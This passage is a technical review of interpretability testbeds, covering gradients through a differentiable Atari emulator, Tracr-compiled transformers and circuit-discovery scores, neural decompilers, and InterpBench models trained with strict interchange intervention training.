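Here Vₖ is what instruction k would produce, and the temperature T controls how evenly the weights are spread. If two instructions score 1 and 0, the first gets 73% of the weight at T = 1 and 99.995% at T = 0.1. But in the soft mode that Maier and colleagues run, the port skips this blend and executes only the instruction the program calls for.

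The third formula is for a branch, an instruction that jumps to another part of the program if a certain flag is set. The program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, either stays on course or moves by an offset δ. The soft version moves it part of the way:

g = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−αz))

soft counter = counter without the jump + g × δ

The number z is 1 if the condition for the jump holds and −1 if it doesn't, and α sets how sharp the decision is. With α = 6 and a jump of 20 bytes, g is 0.9975 if the condition holds, and the soft counter moves by 19.95 bytes.

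A program counter can't stop at 19.95, so the port combines the soft value with the hard one in a straight-through estimator:

STE(soft, hard) = soft + sg(hard − soft)

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that the software treats the bracket as a constant when it computes derivatives. In the example, the value is 19.95 + 0.05 = 20, exactly the hard result. The derivative is that of the soft formula, because the 0.05 is treated as a constant. Paulus and colleagues trace the idea to single-layer perceptrons in 1957, and Bengio and colleagues gave it its present name.

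Soft mode therefore treats different operations quite differently:

| Operation | Gradient in soft mode |
|---|---|
| Contents of a memory cell | True derivative |
| Colour or shape of a sprite | True derivative |
| Branch | Surrogate, from the soft formula |
| Rounding | Surrogate, as if rounding changed nothing |
| Which instruction runs | None |
| Which address the program reads | None |
| Which column a sprite appears in | None without a further repair |

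Under Maier and colleagues' own formulas, memory addresses seem to lack a gradient, although the paper describes the sprite's column as the only quantity that still lacks one. An address is a position in a list, and the exact read has no derivative with respect to it. This also affects branches, because the machine fetches each instruction from the address in the program counter. The surrogate gradient of a branch reaches the counter but has no obvious route from there to the screen. The method looks most reliable for cartridge bytes that store graphics and colours, and least reliable for those that store the program's logic.

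### What the theorems guarantee

In their first theorem, Maier and colleagues prove that soft mode and hard mode go through exactly the same states, whatever the values of T and α. The proof checks each operation. A one-hot read returns the same byte as an ordinary read, a straight-through branch returns the hard counter, and the number format represents every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly, far more than the console needs. Because each operation gives the same result in both modes, the states match at every step of the run. The result holds almost by construction, but it is useful because it means that the gradients belong to the real run of the game rather than to an approximation of it.

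The second theorem is about a fully relaxed version without the straight-through correction, in which the blurred values drive the machine. This version's error at each step shrinks exponentially towards zero as T falls and α rises, provided that no decision is an exact tie. Over many steps, though, the guaranteed bound on the error can grow exponentially.

In the relaxed version, a read also includes neighbouring cells, weighted in proportion to e^(−distance/T). The machine then rounds every blurred value to a whole number, which removes small errors. For the four-byte memory above, reading address 2 at T = 0.14 gives 199.7, which rounds to the correct 200. At T = 0.5 it gives 160.8, which rounds to 161. Maier and colleagues calculate that, for the worst possible bytes, rounding is safe up to about T = 0.144. By a similar calculation, the longest possible jump requires α above about 5.5.

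Space Invaders behaved as predicted. With α = 6 and T = 0.14, the relaxed version matched the exact one for all 3,000 instructions tested. The first error came at instruction 803 with T = 0.15, and at instruction 2 with T = 0.18. Close to the limit, errors can take a long time to appear. In one run at T = 0.1444, the relaxed game ran without error for 2,364 frames, about 40 seconds, before one read rounded the wrong way. A comparison of 60 frames would have missed that error, which is also a reason for some caution about the 64 matches with Xitari.

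Neither theorem shows that the gradients are correct. A surrogate gradient is the derivative of a different function, which a designer chose because it is smooth and resembles the real one. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) calls the substitution "not an assertion, but a construction". The gradient can depend heavily on which function the designer chose. In the branch example, the derivative with respect to z is about 0.30 at α = 6 and less than a millionth at α = 20, although the machine does the same thing in both cases.

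*Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (Gygax and Zenke, 2024) shows that for a single artificial neuron that fires at random, with a probability that depends on its input, a suitably chosen surrogate gradient is exactly the derivative of the neuron's average output. In networks with several layers this generally doesn't hold, and the surrogate need not be the gradient of any function. Bengio and colleagues similarly call the straight-through estimator biased, and note that even its sign is guaranteed to be correct only for a single layer. These single-layer results don't cover an emulated Atari console, which runs thousands of instructions in sequence to draw one frame.

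Surrogate gradients nevertheless work well for training, where an occasional wrong direction does little harm and researchers can check whether the error is falling. Explanations have no such ongoing check, so a heat map in which the surrogate gives a cartridge byte the wrong sign looks as convincing as a correct one.

A surrogate gradient can also vanish when it shouldn't. Paulus and colleagues describe a pitfall that arises when a program multiplies two quantities that each have a straight-through repair. The derivative of a product is

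slope of the first × value of the second + value of the first × slope of the second

The repairs soften the slopes but not the values, so when two values being multiplied are both 0, the whole gradient is still 0. This could happen often in a machine whose state is made of bits, many of them 0. The proposed remedy is to repair the product as a single operation, which requires knowing which operations belong together.

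### The joystick and the cannon

Maier and colleagues tried their gradients on the original Space Invaders program, 35 seconds after start-up. They asked how pushing the joystick to the right, which moves the player's cannon, affects each pixel.

The first gradient map was zero at every pixel, which would incorrectly imply that the joystick has no effect on the screen. The gradient is zero because the joystick affects the picture by changing the column in which the cannon appears, and column numbers are whole numbers, which can't change by the tiny amounts that a gradient measures.

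They then replaced that one step with a differentiable sampler, which can place a sprite between columns. A sprite at column 40.3 contributes 70% of its brightness to column 40 and 30% to column 41. Now a small movement has a small effect. Take a row of pixels with a white object three pixels wide, and move the object a tenth of a pixel to the right:

| | Left edge | Middle | Right edge | Next pixel |
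|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Derivative | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Only the edges change. The repaired map for Space Invaders likewise highlights only the edges of the cannon, so 100% of the gradient falls on the cannon.

They also asked the reverse question, which joystick direction would move the cannon to the right. The scores were +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left, and 0 for up and down. The signs and the two zeros match the game's known controls. Without the sampler, all the scores were zero. The magnitude is harder to interpret, since it presumably depends on the cannon's brightness and how the sampler works.

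This clearly shows that a standard method can fail completely on a real program, and that one can detect the failure because the right answer is known. It is much weaker evidence that gradient methods can explain such a program, because Maier and colleagues used their existing knowledge of how the console positions sprites to decide where to put the sampler. They could not have located the problem from the zero gradient alone, since an input has a zero gradient both when it has no effect and when its effect passes through a whole number.

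A researcher without that knowledge could still discover that the zero gradient is wrong by pushing the joystick and watching the cannon move. Intervening on intermediate values could then narrow down where the gradient disappears. But by that point the researcher would have learned from interventions most of what the gradient was supposed to reveal.

Maier and colleagues also give few details of how the derivative travels from the joystick to the cannon's position. Along this path, the program reads the joystick, decides whether to move the cannon, and later times its write to the graphics chip accordingly. The soft formulas handle decisions and timing worst. If Maier and colleagues supplied the link between joystick and position themselves, the correct signs were partly built in. A more demanding test would fix all the repairs in advance and then cover many inputs and objects, including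 inputs that have no effect.

Blocked gradients are less of a problem in ordinary neural networks because most operations there are smooth, but they still occur. A common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, outputs zero for every negative input, so its gradient there is also zero. A gradient-based score can therefore miss a neuron that is currently off but would matter if its input rose far enough.

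### A hidden source of randomness in the reference

Xitari is supposed to be deterministic, but Maier and colleagues found one game for which it isn't. The cartridge contains extra memory, and the game's demonstration sequence uses that memory's start-up contents as a source of random numbers. Xitari fills the memory with values based on the time of day instead of the user's seed, so the demonstration looks different on every run. The differences appear only on the screen, not in the console's 128 bytes of RAM. Maier and colleagues don't name the game, but Elevator Action is the only one of the 64 with that kind of cartridge. They fixed the seed in both their ports and the reference to reach 64 matches out of 64, and they have prepared a correction for Xitari.

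Some of the most persistent mismatches in the other games also came from the machine's state before a game begins. At start-up the emulator checks the display format, which leaves certain counters at values that some games never reset. Someone who knew the cartridge's code perfectly, but not this detail of the emulator, would predict the wrong behaviour.

This qualifies the claim that such software is "fully known". Xitari's source code has been public for years, so anyone could have found the ignored seed, but it was noticed only when the output of two programs had to match on every pixel. That comparison exposes random errors, because no port can match them, but a bug that produces the same wrong result every time would be copied into both ports and count as a success.

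A copied bug is often harmless when testing interpretability methods, because the mechanism to explain is the emulator's, not the original 1977 console's. It does matter if researchers use the console's manuals as the answer key. Hidden randomness is a more serious problem. A researcher who flips a bit and reruns the game would wrongly attribute every difference caused by the clock to that bit. Researchers can easily check for this by first running the unmodified game twice and comparing both the screens and the RAM.

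### Work still to do on this testbed

Maier and colleagues state that they have built a testbed and not yet a benchmark. They don't rank attribution methods, and the cannon experiment is a proof of concept on one scene of one game. Their gradients explain how the console turns joystick movements into pictures, whereas most work on saliency maps for Atari is meant to explain why an agent chose a movement. They don't study a trained agent. Connecting one to the console would make the game's half of the interaction transparent, but the agent's mechanism would be no better understood.

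Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of attribution methods on this system between June and early December 2026. The main obstacle is probably the lack of reference answers, because to score a heat map, someone has to work out which bytes and registers a given pixel should depend on. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. On an ordinary graphics card, Jaxtari executes close to three million processor instructions per second across some 4,000 parallel games, and computing gradients adds only about 5% to the running time.

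*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a different system with almost the same name, uses more than 45 Atari games rewritten by hand in JAX instead of running the original cartridges. The researchers check that these games look and play like the originals and that agents learn them in a similar way, but they don't try to match the originals bit for bit. They use the system to test agents, and find that agents trained on the standard games often do worse on modified versions, even when the modification makes the game simpler.

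The rewritten games would have a clear advantage as a testbed for explanations because their code stores quantities such as the players' positions and the ball's speed as named variables, so nobody has to recover them from unlabelled bytes. But Delfosse and colleagues wrote this mechanism themselves, in readable modern code. A method that succeeds on it may still fail on the original program, where one byte can serve several purposes and the timing of a write can matter as much as its value.

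## Programs compiled into transformer weights

Unlike the emulated Atari, compiled transformers have named variables and let researchers try language-model methods without adapting them first. Most work on compiled transformers uses the compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) present in *Tracr*.

### The RASP language

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP in 2021 to describe the kinds of computation a transformer can do. A RASP program operates on whole sequences and starts with two, called tokens and indices. For the input "hello", tokens is (h, e, l, l, o) and indices gives the positions, (0, 1, 2, 3, 4).

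An elementwise operation changes the value at each position without using the other positions. For instance, multiplying the indices by 3 gives (0, 3, 6, 9, 12). An MLP layer can do this because it also works on one position at a time.

Select and aggregate move information between positions, as an attention head does. Select compares every item of one sequence with every item of another and produces a grid of ones and zeros. Aggregate uses each row of the grid to pick values from a sequence, and averages them. Suppose the condition is that the column's number is smaller than the row's, and the values are 10, 20 and 30:

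| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Average of the selected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Row 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (nothing selected) |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (10 + 20) ÷ 2 = 15 |

RASP can also count the ones in each row, an operation called selector width. This is enough to sort a list that has no duplicates. For (30, 10, 20), the program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one and gets (2, 0, 1). These counts are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, starting from 0, so a second select and aggregate can move them there.

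### From program to weights

Tracr first turns the program into a graph with one node per operation. It then lists the values each node could produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite.

Tracr then translates each node separately. Elementwise operations become MLPs, and each pair of select and aggregate operations becomes an attention head. Tracr stores a categorical variable as a one-hot vector, with one dimension per possible value, and a numerical variable as the value along a single dimension. An MLP that turns one categorical variable into another is a lookup table.

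These tables grow quickly. An operation on two variables with 10 possible values each needs 100 entries. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) describe a later compiler that uses a short list of rules instead and also allows loops, but they use it mainly to study which algorithms transformers can represent and learn.

Next, Tracr assigns the pieces to layers. Attention and MLP layers have to alternate, and each piece must run after the pieces whose results it uses. Tracr chooses the assignment by rules of thumb, so the network is sometimes larger than necessary.

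Finally, Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable throughout the network and fills in the weight matrices. In each head, one matrix compares the two sequences named in the select operation. Another reads the values and writes their average to the dimensions of the result.

A real attention head can't produce exact ones and zeros, because softmax gives every token some weight. The weights also always add up to 1, even when the program selects nothing. Tracr handles both problems by putting a start marker before every input and multiplying all scores by 100. In an ordinary select operation, a selected token then scores 100, the start marker 50 and every other token 0. If the program selects two tokens, each gets a weight of almost exactly ½, and the marker gets about 10⁻²². If the program selects nothing, the marker gets nearly all the weight.

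This design makes some conditions hard to compile. Suppose a programmer wants to select the tokens that meet condition A or condition B. Adding the two scores gives 2 for tokens that meet both and 1 for tokens that meet only one. Multiplying the scores by 100 then gives practically all the attention to the tokens that meet both. Tracr therefore rejects such combinations, although a programmer can usually rewrite the program to avoid them. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the original RASP paper. But RASP cannot express a probability distribution over the next token, which is what a language model produces.

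The weights also don't always follow the program literally. To count w selected tokens, a compiled head attends equally to those tokens and the start marker, so the marker's weight is

a = 1 ÷ (1 + w)

and the next MLP recovers the count as w = 1 ÷ a − 1. For two tokens, a is ⅓ and w is 2. The RASP program contains only a count, whereas the network computes a fraction and inverts it. Anyone who uses the program as an answer key needs to know this.

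### A program worked by hand

The main example of Lindner and colleagues calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Take the input "x a c x". The first line gives is_x = (1, 0, 0, 1). The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, so the current token counts too. The third averages is_x over the selected positions. Leaving out the start marker's negligible share, the attention weights are:

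| Current token | x | a | c | x | Average of is_x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (position 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a (position 1) | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| c (position 2) | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| x (position 3) | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = ½ |

The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input token, its position, and a constant 1. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first attention layer does nothing, because the program starts with an elementwise step but the architecture starts with attention. The first MLP writes is_x. The second attention layer computes the averages in the table and writes them to the frac_prevs dimension. The last MLP does nothing, and the output layer reads the averages from frac_prevs.

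Probes could mislead someone about where even this tiny network computes a variable. A probe trained to detect whether the current token is "x" would succeed at every layer, including before the first MLP has computed is_x, because the input already has a dimension for "x".

### Recovering the circuits

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first tests of a method on Tracr models in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at a network's output and works back towards its input. At each connection, it replaces the value passing along it and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, it permanently removes the connection. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit.

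"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested ACDC on the fraction program, whose circuit has 10 connections, and on a program that reverses a list, whose circuit has 15. It compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts to keep, and with head importance scores, which rank parts by gradients. The table shows edge AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random true connection above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The values used to replace removed activations came from a run on a different input or were zeros.

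| Method | Fraction, other input | Fraction, zeros | Reverse, other input | Reverse, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| Head importance | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

With zeros, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly, and it did so at any threshold above zero. With values from another input it did badly, even though Conmy and colleagues had made an allowance for these models. Positions are the same in every input, so an ordinary swap can't reveal parts that depend only on position. They therefore randomised the position information in the other input. (Scores well below 0.5 look worse than guessing, but this is probably due in part to the pessimistic way they filled the gaps between measured points.)

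Zeros probably work so well here because a compiled part that has nothing to contribute outputs exactly zero, so replacing its output with zero changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues also compared ACDC's circuits with ones that human researchers had described for three behaviours of trained language models. But there, zeros gave worse results in all three cases on their main measure of change in the output. On the task of working out who receives an object in a sentence, the score fell from 0.869 to 0.539. If the human-made circuits are roughly right, a researcher who had used Tracr models to choose between the two settings would have picked the one that does worse on trained models.

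Conmy and colleagues also built a one-layer transformer by hand to show a case where ACDC fails. Two heads each output 1, and an MLP computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1. Setting one head to zero therefore changes nothing, so ACDC removes it, and then has to keep the other. It finds only one of the two true inputs. Subnetwork probing also finds one, along with several parts that don't belong, and head importance finds neither. The single lesions of Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network missed interactions for a similar reason. Neither of the two compiled programs exposed this flaw, which suggests that a perfect score on them is a fairly low bar.

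Later methods have matched that result. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) recovered the same two circuits perfectly. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports a method that found every neuron in the circuits of four compiled programs, which copy, echo, reverse and swap parts of a string. These results are good evidence that the methods work as intended in easy cases, but such tests can no longer show which method is best.

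### TracrBench and newer tests

Two or four programs are a small sample, and writing more in RASP by hand is slow. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 programs and their compiled transformers in *TracrBench*. They asked language models to suggest simple algorithms, picked suitable ones by hand, and added some from earlier work. One program replaces each item in a list with 0 if its position is even and 1 if it is odd. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the other 72.

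Every program had to pass five checks:

1. It runs without errors.
2. It gives the same answers as an ordinary Python function on 1,000 random lists of up to 10 items.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator, which catches some programs that Tracr would translate wrongly.
4. It compiles into weights without errors.
5. The compiled transformer gives the right answers on the same 1,000 lists.

The checks compare only final answers, so they could miss a compiler bug that affects only intermediate values. This limitation matters less here than for a trained network, because Tracr builds the intermediate steps directly from the program.

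Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP operations. The longest uses 43, and the largest compiled transformer has 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer also used 101 of the programs to test how well language models write RASP. GPT-4 Turbo did best. With up to five attempts at each program, it got 57 right, mostly the easy ones, but it solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. The models tested were from early 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

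In the newest work, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained new transformers to implement 30 RASP programs from TracrBench, following the InterpBench procedure. They kept only the 8 that passed their reconstruction check, which suggests that a program that compiles cleanly can still be hard to train into a more ordinary network.

Tan and colleagues combined these 8 with existing InterpBench models and trained a graph neural network, which takes a network of connections as input, to predict which connections belong to the circuit. Unlike ACDC and most other methods, which start afresh for each model, this one learns from models whose circuits are known. Its median edge AUROC on 16 unseen models was 0.946. The median was still 0.926 when the network could not pass information between neighbouring connections, so most of its success came from assessing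 connections one at a time. Another method they adapted, which has to be fitted to each model separately, scored 0.950. Only one of the 16 models came from TracrBench, so the results provide very little evidence about how well these methods work on TracrBench programs.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, even if nobody knows what that algorithm is. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and the other two count. They turned each program into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it with different weights and architectures.

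Their method makes altered copies of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own copy or to those of the other network. If both networks use the same algorithm, either should come out closer about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

1 − |s ÷ n − 1|

where s is the number of times that a network's own copy was closer, in n rounds of two comparisons each. If the own copy wins half the comparisons, s = n and the score is 1. If it always wins, s = 2n and the score is 0.

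Average agreement was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The first average seems to include comparisons of each program with itself, so agreement between different sorting programs is probably lower. Still, the method clearly separated two algorithms that compute the same function, which comparing their outputs could not do.

### Translating weights back into code

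Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, and Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained networks to recover a program from the weights it was compiled into. They made their training data by generating and compiling large numbers of random RASP programs. Baker's best model correctly predicted up to 73% of a program's tokens on standard Tracr weights.

Thurnherr and Riesen used about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines. Their decompiler has the same kind of architecture as Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. It takes each weight matrix as one token and writes the program one piece at a time. They ran two tests on 1,000 new programs. In one, the decompiler predicted each piece from the correct preceding pieces. In the other, it continued from its own output, as it would in real use.

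| Result | Given the correct beginning | Continuing from its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Code identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Code that compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Code that gives the same outputs | 41% | 73% |

The decompiler does better in the last two rows when it has less help, probably because the same program can be written in many ways. For example, two lines that don't depend on each other can come in either order. A decompiler that continues from its own output can stick to one order, but one that keeps receiving a beginning written by someone else may mix the two and produce code that doesn't run.

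The 73% for matching outputs measures only whether the decompiler found the right function, whereas Baker's 73% is a share of tokens. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs on 1,000 inputs as at least one other program, while only about 5% had the same code as another. Matching a program's outputs is therefore much easier than matching its steps.

On the other hand, requiring identical code is too strict. In one case the original program took the absolute value of a count, and the decompiler's version replaced negative values with zero. A count is never negative, so the two do the same thing. Different programs may even compile to identical weights, in which case no decompiler could tell which was the original. The share of mechanisms that the decompiler recovered must lie between 26% and 73%, and these measures can't narrow that range.

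The test programs were also relatively easy. Thurnherr and Riesen discarded any program that Tracr could not compile properly, that took minutes to compile, or that had more than 15 lines. The decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it translates. The researchers say a person may need several minutes to understand even one of these short programs.

Baker points out that a programmer could write an exact decompiler for Tracr weights without any machine learning, but it would be useless for anything else. Researchers train decompilers instead in the hope that they will generalise to ordinary networks. A high score on Tracr weights is weak evidence that a decompiler will do so, because it may have learned patterns specific to Tracr's output. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a decompilation procedure for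 small transformers trained in the usual way.

### How compiled weights differ from learned ones

A compiled attention head gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and almost none to the rest, while heads in trained models can give different tokens any mixture of weights. This can cause problems for gradient-based methods. For example, a program that reverses a list copies one token to each position, so the selected token gets a weight of almost exactly 1. A slight change in the token's score hardly affects that weight, so the gradient with respect to the score is almost zero, even though selecting a different token would change the answer. The whole-number positions of sprites on the Atari cause the same problem.

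Each variable also has its own dimensions, which makes a compiled model very easy to read. Someone with the list of labels can read the value of frac_prevs from a single number in the residual stream. There is no superposition, so a sparse autoencoder has no overlapping features to separate. Rotating the whole residual stream would hide the labels, as Lindner and colleagues note, but the variables would remain separate.

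Most of the numbers in a compiled network's weight matrices are zero. Thurnherr and Riesen describe compiled weights as very sparse apart from some regular patterns, and trained weights as dense and unstructured. Much of a compiled network also goes unused, because Tracr reserves dimensions for a variable in every layer even if only one layer uses it.

Perhaps the most important difference for circuit methods is that a compiled network contains only its program. GPT-J can do thousands of things besides addition, so a method for finding its addition circuit has to separate the relevant parts from the rest. In the fraction model, every part that does anything belongs to the circuit. One could find most of the circuit without running the network, by checking which parts write to dimensions that other parts read. This makes the perfect scores on Tracr models much less impressive.

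Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that failure on Tracr models counts against a method, because a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, but that success doesn't show the method works on trained models. They therefore recommend TracrBench for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues also call success on compiled models a minimum bar, but they add that some methods might rely on features that only real models have. This seems right, so failures also need careful interpretation. For example, ACDC's poor scores when it uses values from another input may have more to do with compiled models than with ACDC.

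### Compressing a compiled model

To make their models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues tried squeezing them into fewer dimensions. They added one matrix, W, which compresses everything that a layer writes to the residual stream and, in transposed form, expands everything that a layer reads from it. They trained only W and kept all the original weights fixed. The training minimised

error in the final output + Σᵢ |hᵢ − ĥᵢ|²

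where hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original model and ĥᵢ is the corresponding output in the compressed one. The second term is there to preserve the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

The fraction model needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions to do the task essentially as well as before. In a version with 8 dimensions, is_x, frac_prevs and the input variable for "x" mostly kept separate dimensions. The model dropped the dimensions for the other letters, which the task doesn't need, and stored the positions as overlapping directions. This overlap is an example of superposition in a network whose features are all known in advance. The "x" input and is_x also shared some space, presumably because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard compression technique that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not single out the variables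 the task needs.

After compression, the sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original model. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of outputs, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed at about 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's target position. The original model stores it as a one-hot vector, so with five positions numbered from 0, position 2 is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The compressed model appears to store it as a single quantity that grows with the position.

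On this account, the compressed model still computes where each number should go and then moves it there, so it performs the original steps with one variable in a new format. But the evidence comes from inspecting the layers' outputs. A swap test like that of Geiger and colleagues would be more direct. It would copy the supposed target position from one run into another and check whether the number moves to the predicted place.

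The result is a problem for making compiled models realistic while keeping their ground truth. Lindner and colleagues froze every original weight and penalised changes to the intermediate values, but the encoding still changed. Tracr's labels therefore no longer exactly describe the compressed model. If a method correctly reported that the model stores the target position as a single quantity, a researcher using the original labels would mark it wrong.

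## Networks trained to contain a planted circuit

When Lindner and colleagues compressed their compiled networks, the labels on the variables stopped being exact. Another way to get realistic weights is to train a network from scratch to follow a program. The weights then come from gradient descent, as in an ordinary model, and the ground truth comes from the training objective, which penalises the network when its parts don't behave like the program's variables.

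### Interchange intervention training

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* calls the basic technique interchange intervention training, or IIT. The designer chooses a program and decides which part of the network should hold each variable. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the program on the source and record one variable. Run it on the base with that value inserted, and note the output.
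3. Do the same in the network with the part that should hold the variable.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the program's.

For a variable V, the loss adds up the differences over pairs of a base b and a source s:

IIT loss = Σ Loss(program on b with V from s, network on b with the matching part from s)

The copied value also depends on the weights, so the correction passes back through both runs.

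A tiny network for the logical AND of two inputs shows why ordinary training isn't enough. It computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1. Only the input (1, 1) reaches that, with 1.05, so all four answers are right. The program stores x₁ and x₂ as separate variables, and the designer wants h₁ and h₂ to play those roles. Take h₁ from a run on (1, 0), where it is 0.45, and insert it into a run on (0, 1), where h₂ is 0.5. In the program both variables are now 1, so the answer is "true". The network's sum is 0.95, so its answer is "false".

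Each of the two variables has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so there are 32 such tests. The network fails 6, for an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. A single training step on a failing pair raises the weights of 0.45 and 0.5 by about 0.05 and lowers the threshold by the same amount. The network then passes all 32 tests, and its answers to ordinary inputs don't change. The failures occurred only in combinations of h₁ and h₂ that no real input produces, so IIT partly trains a network for states it never enters in normal use.

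If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, training uses a sample of pairs and the loss rarely reaches exactly zero, so researchers report accuracy on new pairs instead. The technique's inventors wanted networks that generalise better, not testbeds, and on three tasks involving images and language it did better than both data augmentation and training on several tasks at once.

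### The strict version

IIT never tests the parts of the network that the designer left out of the circuit. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a three-node network that computes 3x + 2, where only one node belongs to the circuit. The circuit node computes 3x, the other two compute x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three plus 2. For x = 2 the output is 6 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 8, which is correct. Replacing the circuit node's value with one from another run also gives the right result, because the other two nodes cancel. But if the node that computes x is given its value from a run with x = 5, the output becomes 6 + 5 − 2 + 2 = 11. A researcher who correctly reported that this node affects the output would be scored as wrong, because the answer key leaves the node out of the circuit.

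Strict interchange intervention training, or SIIT, therefore also swaps parts outside the circuit and penalises any departure from the correct answer:

strictness loss = Σ Loss(correct answer for b, network on b with an outside part from s)

A third term penalises wrong answers when nothing has been swapped.

| Term | What zero loss guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | Swapping a variable in the program and the matching part of the network has the same effect | Whether other parts also affect the output, and how each part does its computation |
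| Strictness | Swapping any one outside part leaves the answer correct | Constant contributions, and outside parts that can replace one another |
| Behaviour | Ordinary runs give the right answer | The whole mechanism |

In the 3x + 2 example, an outside node that always outputs 2 would pass the strictness test, because its value is the same in every run. The guarantees also cover only the kinds of input used in training.

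Parts outside the planted circuit are harder to rule out when they can replace one another. If two of them carry the same information and either is enough, swapping only one has no effect. For the models they added later, Gupta and colleagues chose each outside part with 50% probability and swapped all the chosen parts together, so any given pair changes together in a quarter of the steps. They also summed the three losses, because updating the weights separately for each had made training less stable.

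### The InterpBench models

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers. The program is written in RASP for 85 of them, and Tracr's compiled version supplies the correct outputs during training, including those after swaps. Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of these in the original paper. They later added 69, of which 59 use programs from TracrBench. The tasks include computing the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", removing repeated tokens and flagging spam by keywords.

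The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, whereas the compiled ones usually have one or two, which leaves room for heads outside the circuit. Each head in the compiled network corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP corresponds to the MLP in that layer. For the 16 main models, training continued until the network passed every swap test on a validation set, for parts inside and outside the circuit.

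The remaining model does a language task called indirect object identification. Given "After Ana and Luis had lunch, Luis handed the keys to", the right continuation is "Ana". Earlier researchers had proposed a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, and Gupta and colleagues planted a simplified version with three components:

- The duplicate token head finds the first position of a repeated name, here "Luis", and outputs −1 if no name repeats.
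- The S-inhibition head fetches the name at that position and passes it on.
- The name mover head raises the logits of all names except that one.

The transformer has six layers of four heads, and each component of the planted circuit corresponds to an entire layer. The ground truth therefore specifies which layer finds the repeated name, but not what each head in that layer does.

### Checks that the circuit is really there

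Gupta and colleagues swapped each part of each network in turn and counted how often the answer changed. In the indirect-object model, swapping a part of the circuit changed the answer in 48% to 100% of cases, while swapping a part outside it changed the answer in at most 0.1%. Across the 16 main models, the largest effect of any outside part was 9%, in the fraction task. Networks trained with plain IIT had several outside parts with large effects, so the strictness term matters. In GPT-2 small itself, circuit parts are much less distinct from other parts. Swapping a part of the published indirect-object circuit changed the answer in 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for other parts, and some parts outside the circuit had more effect than some parts inside it.

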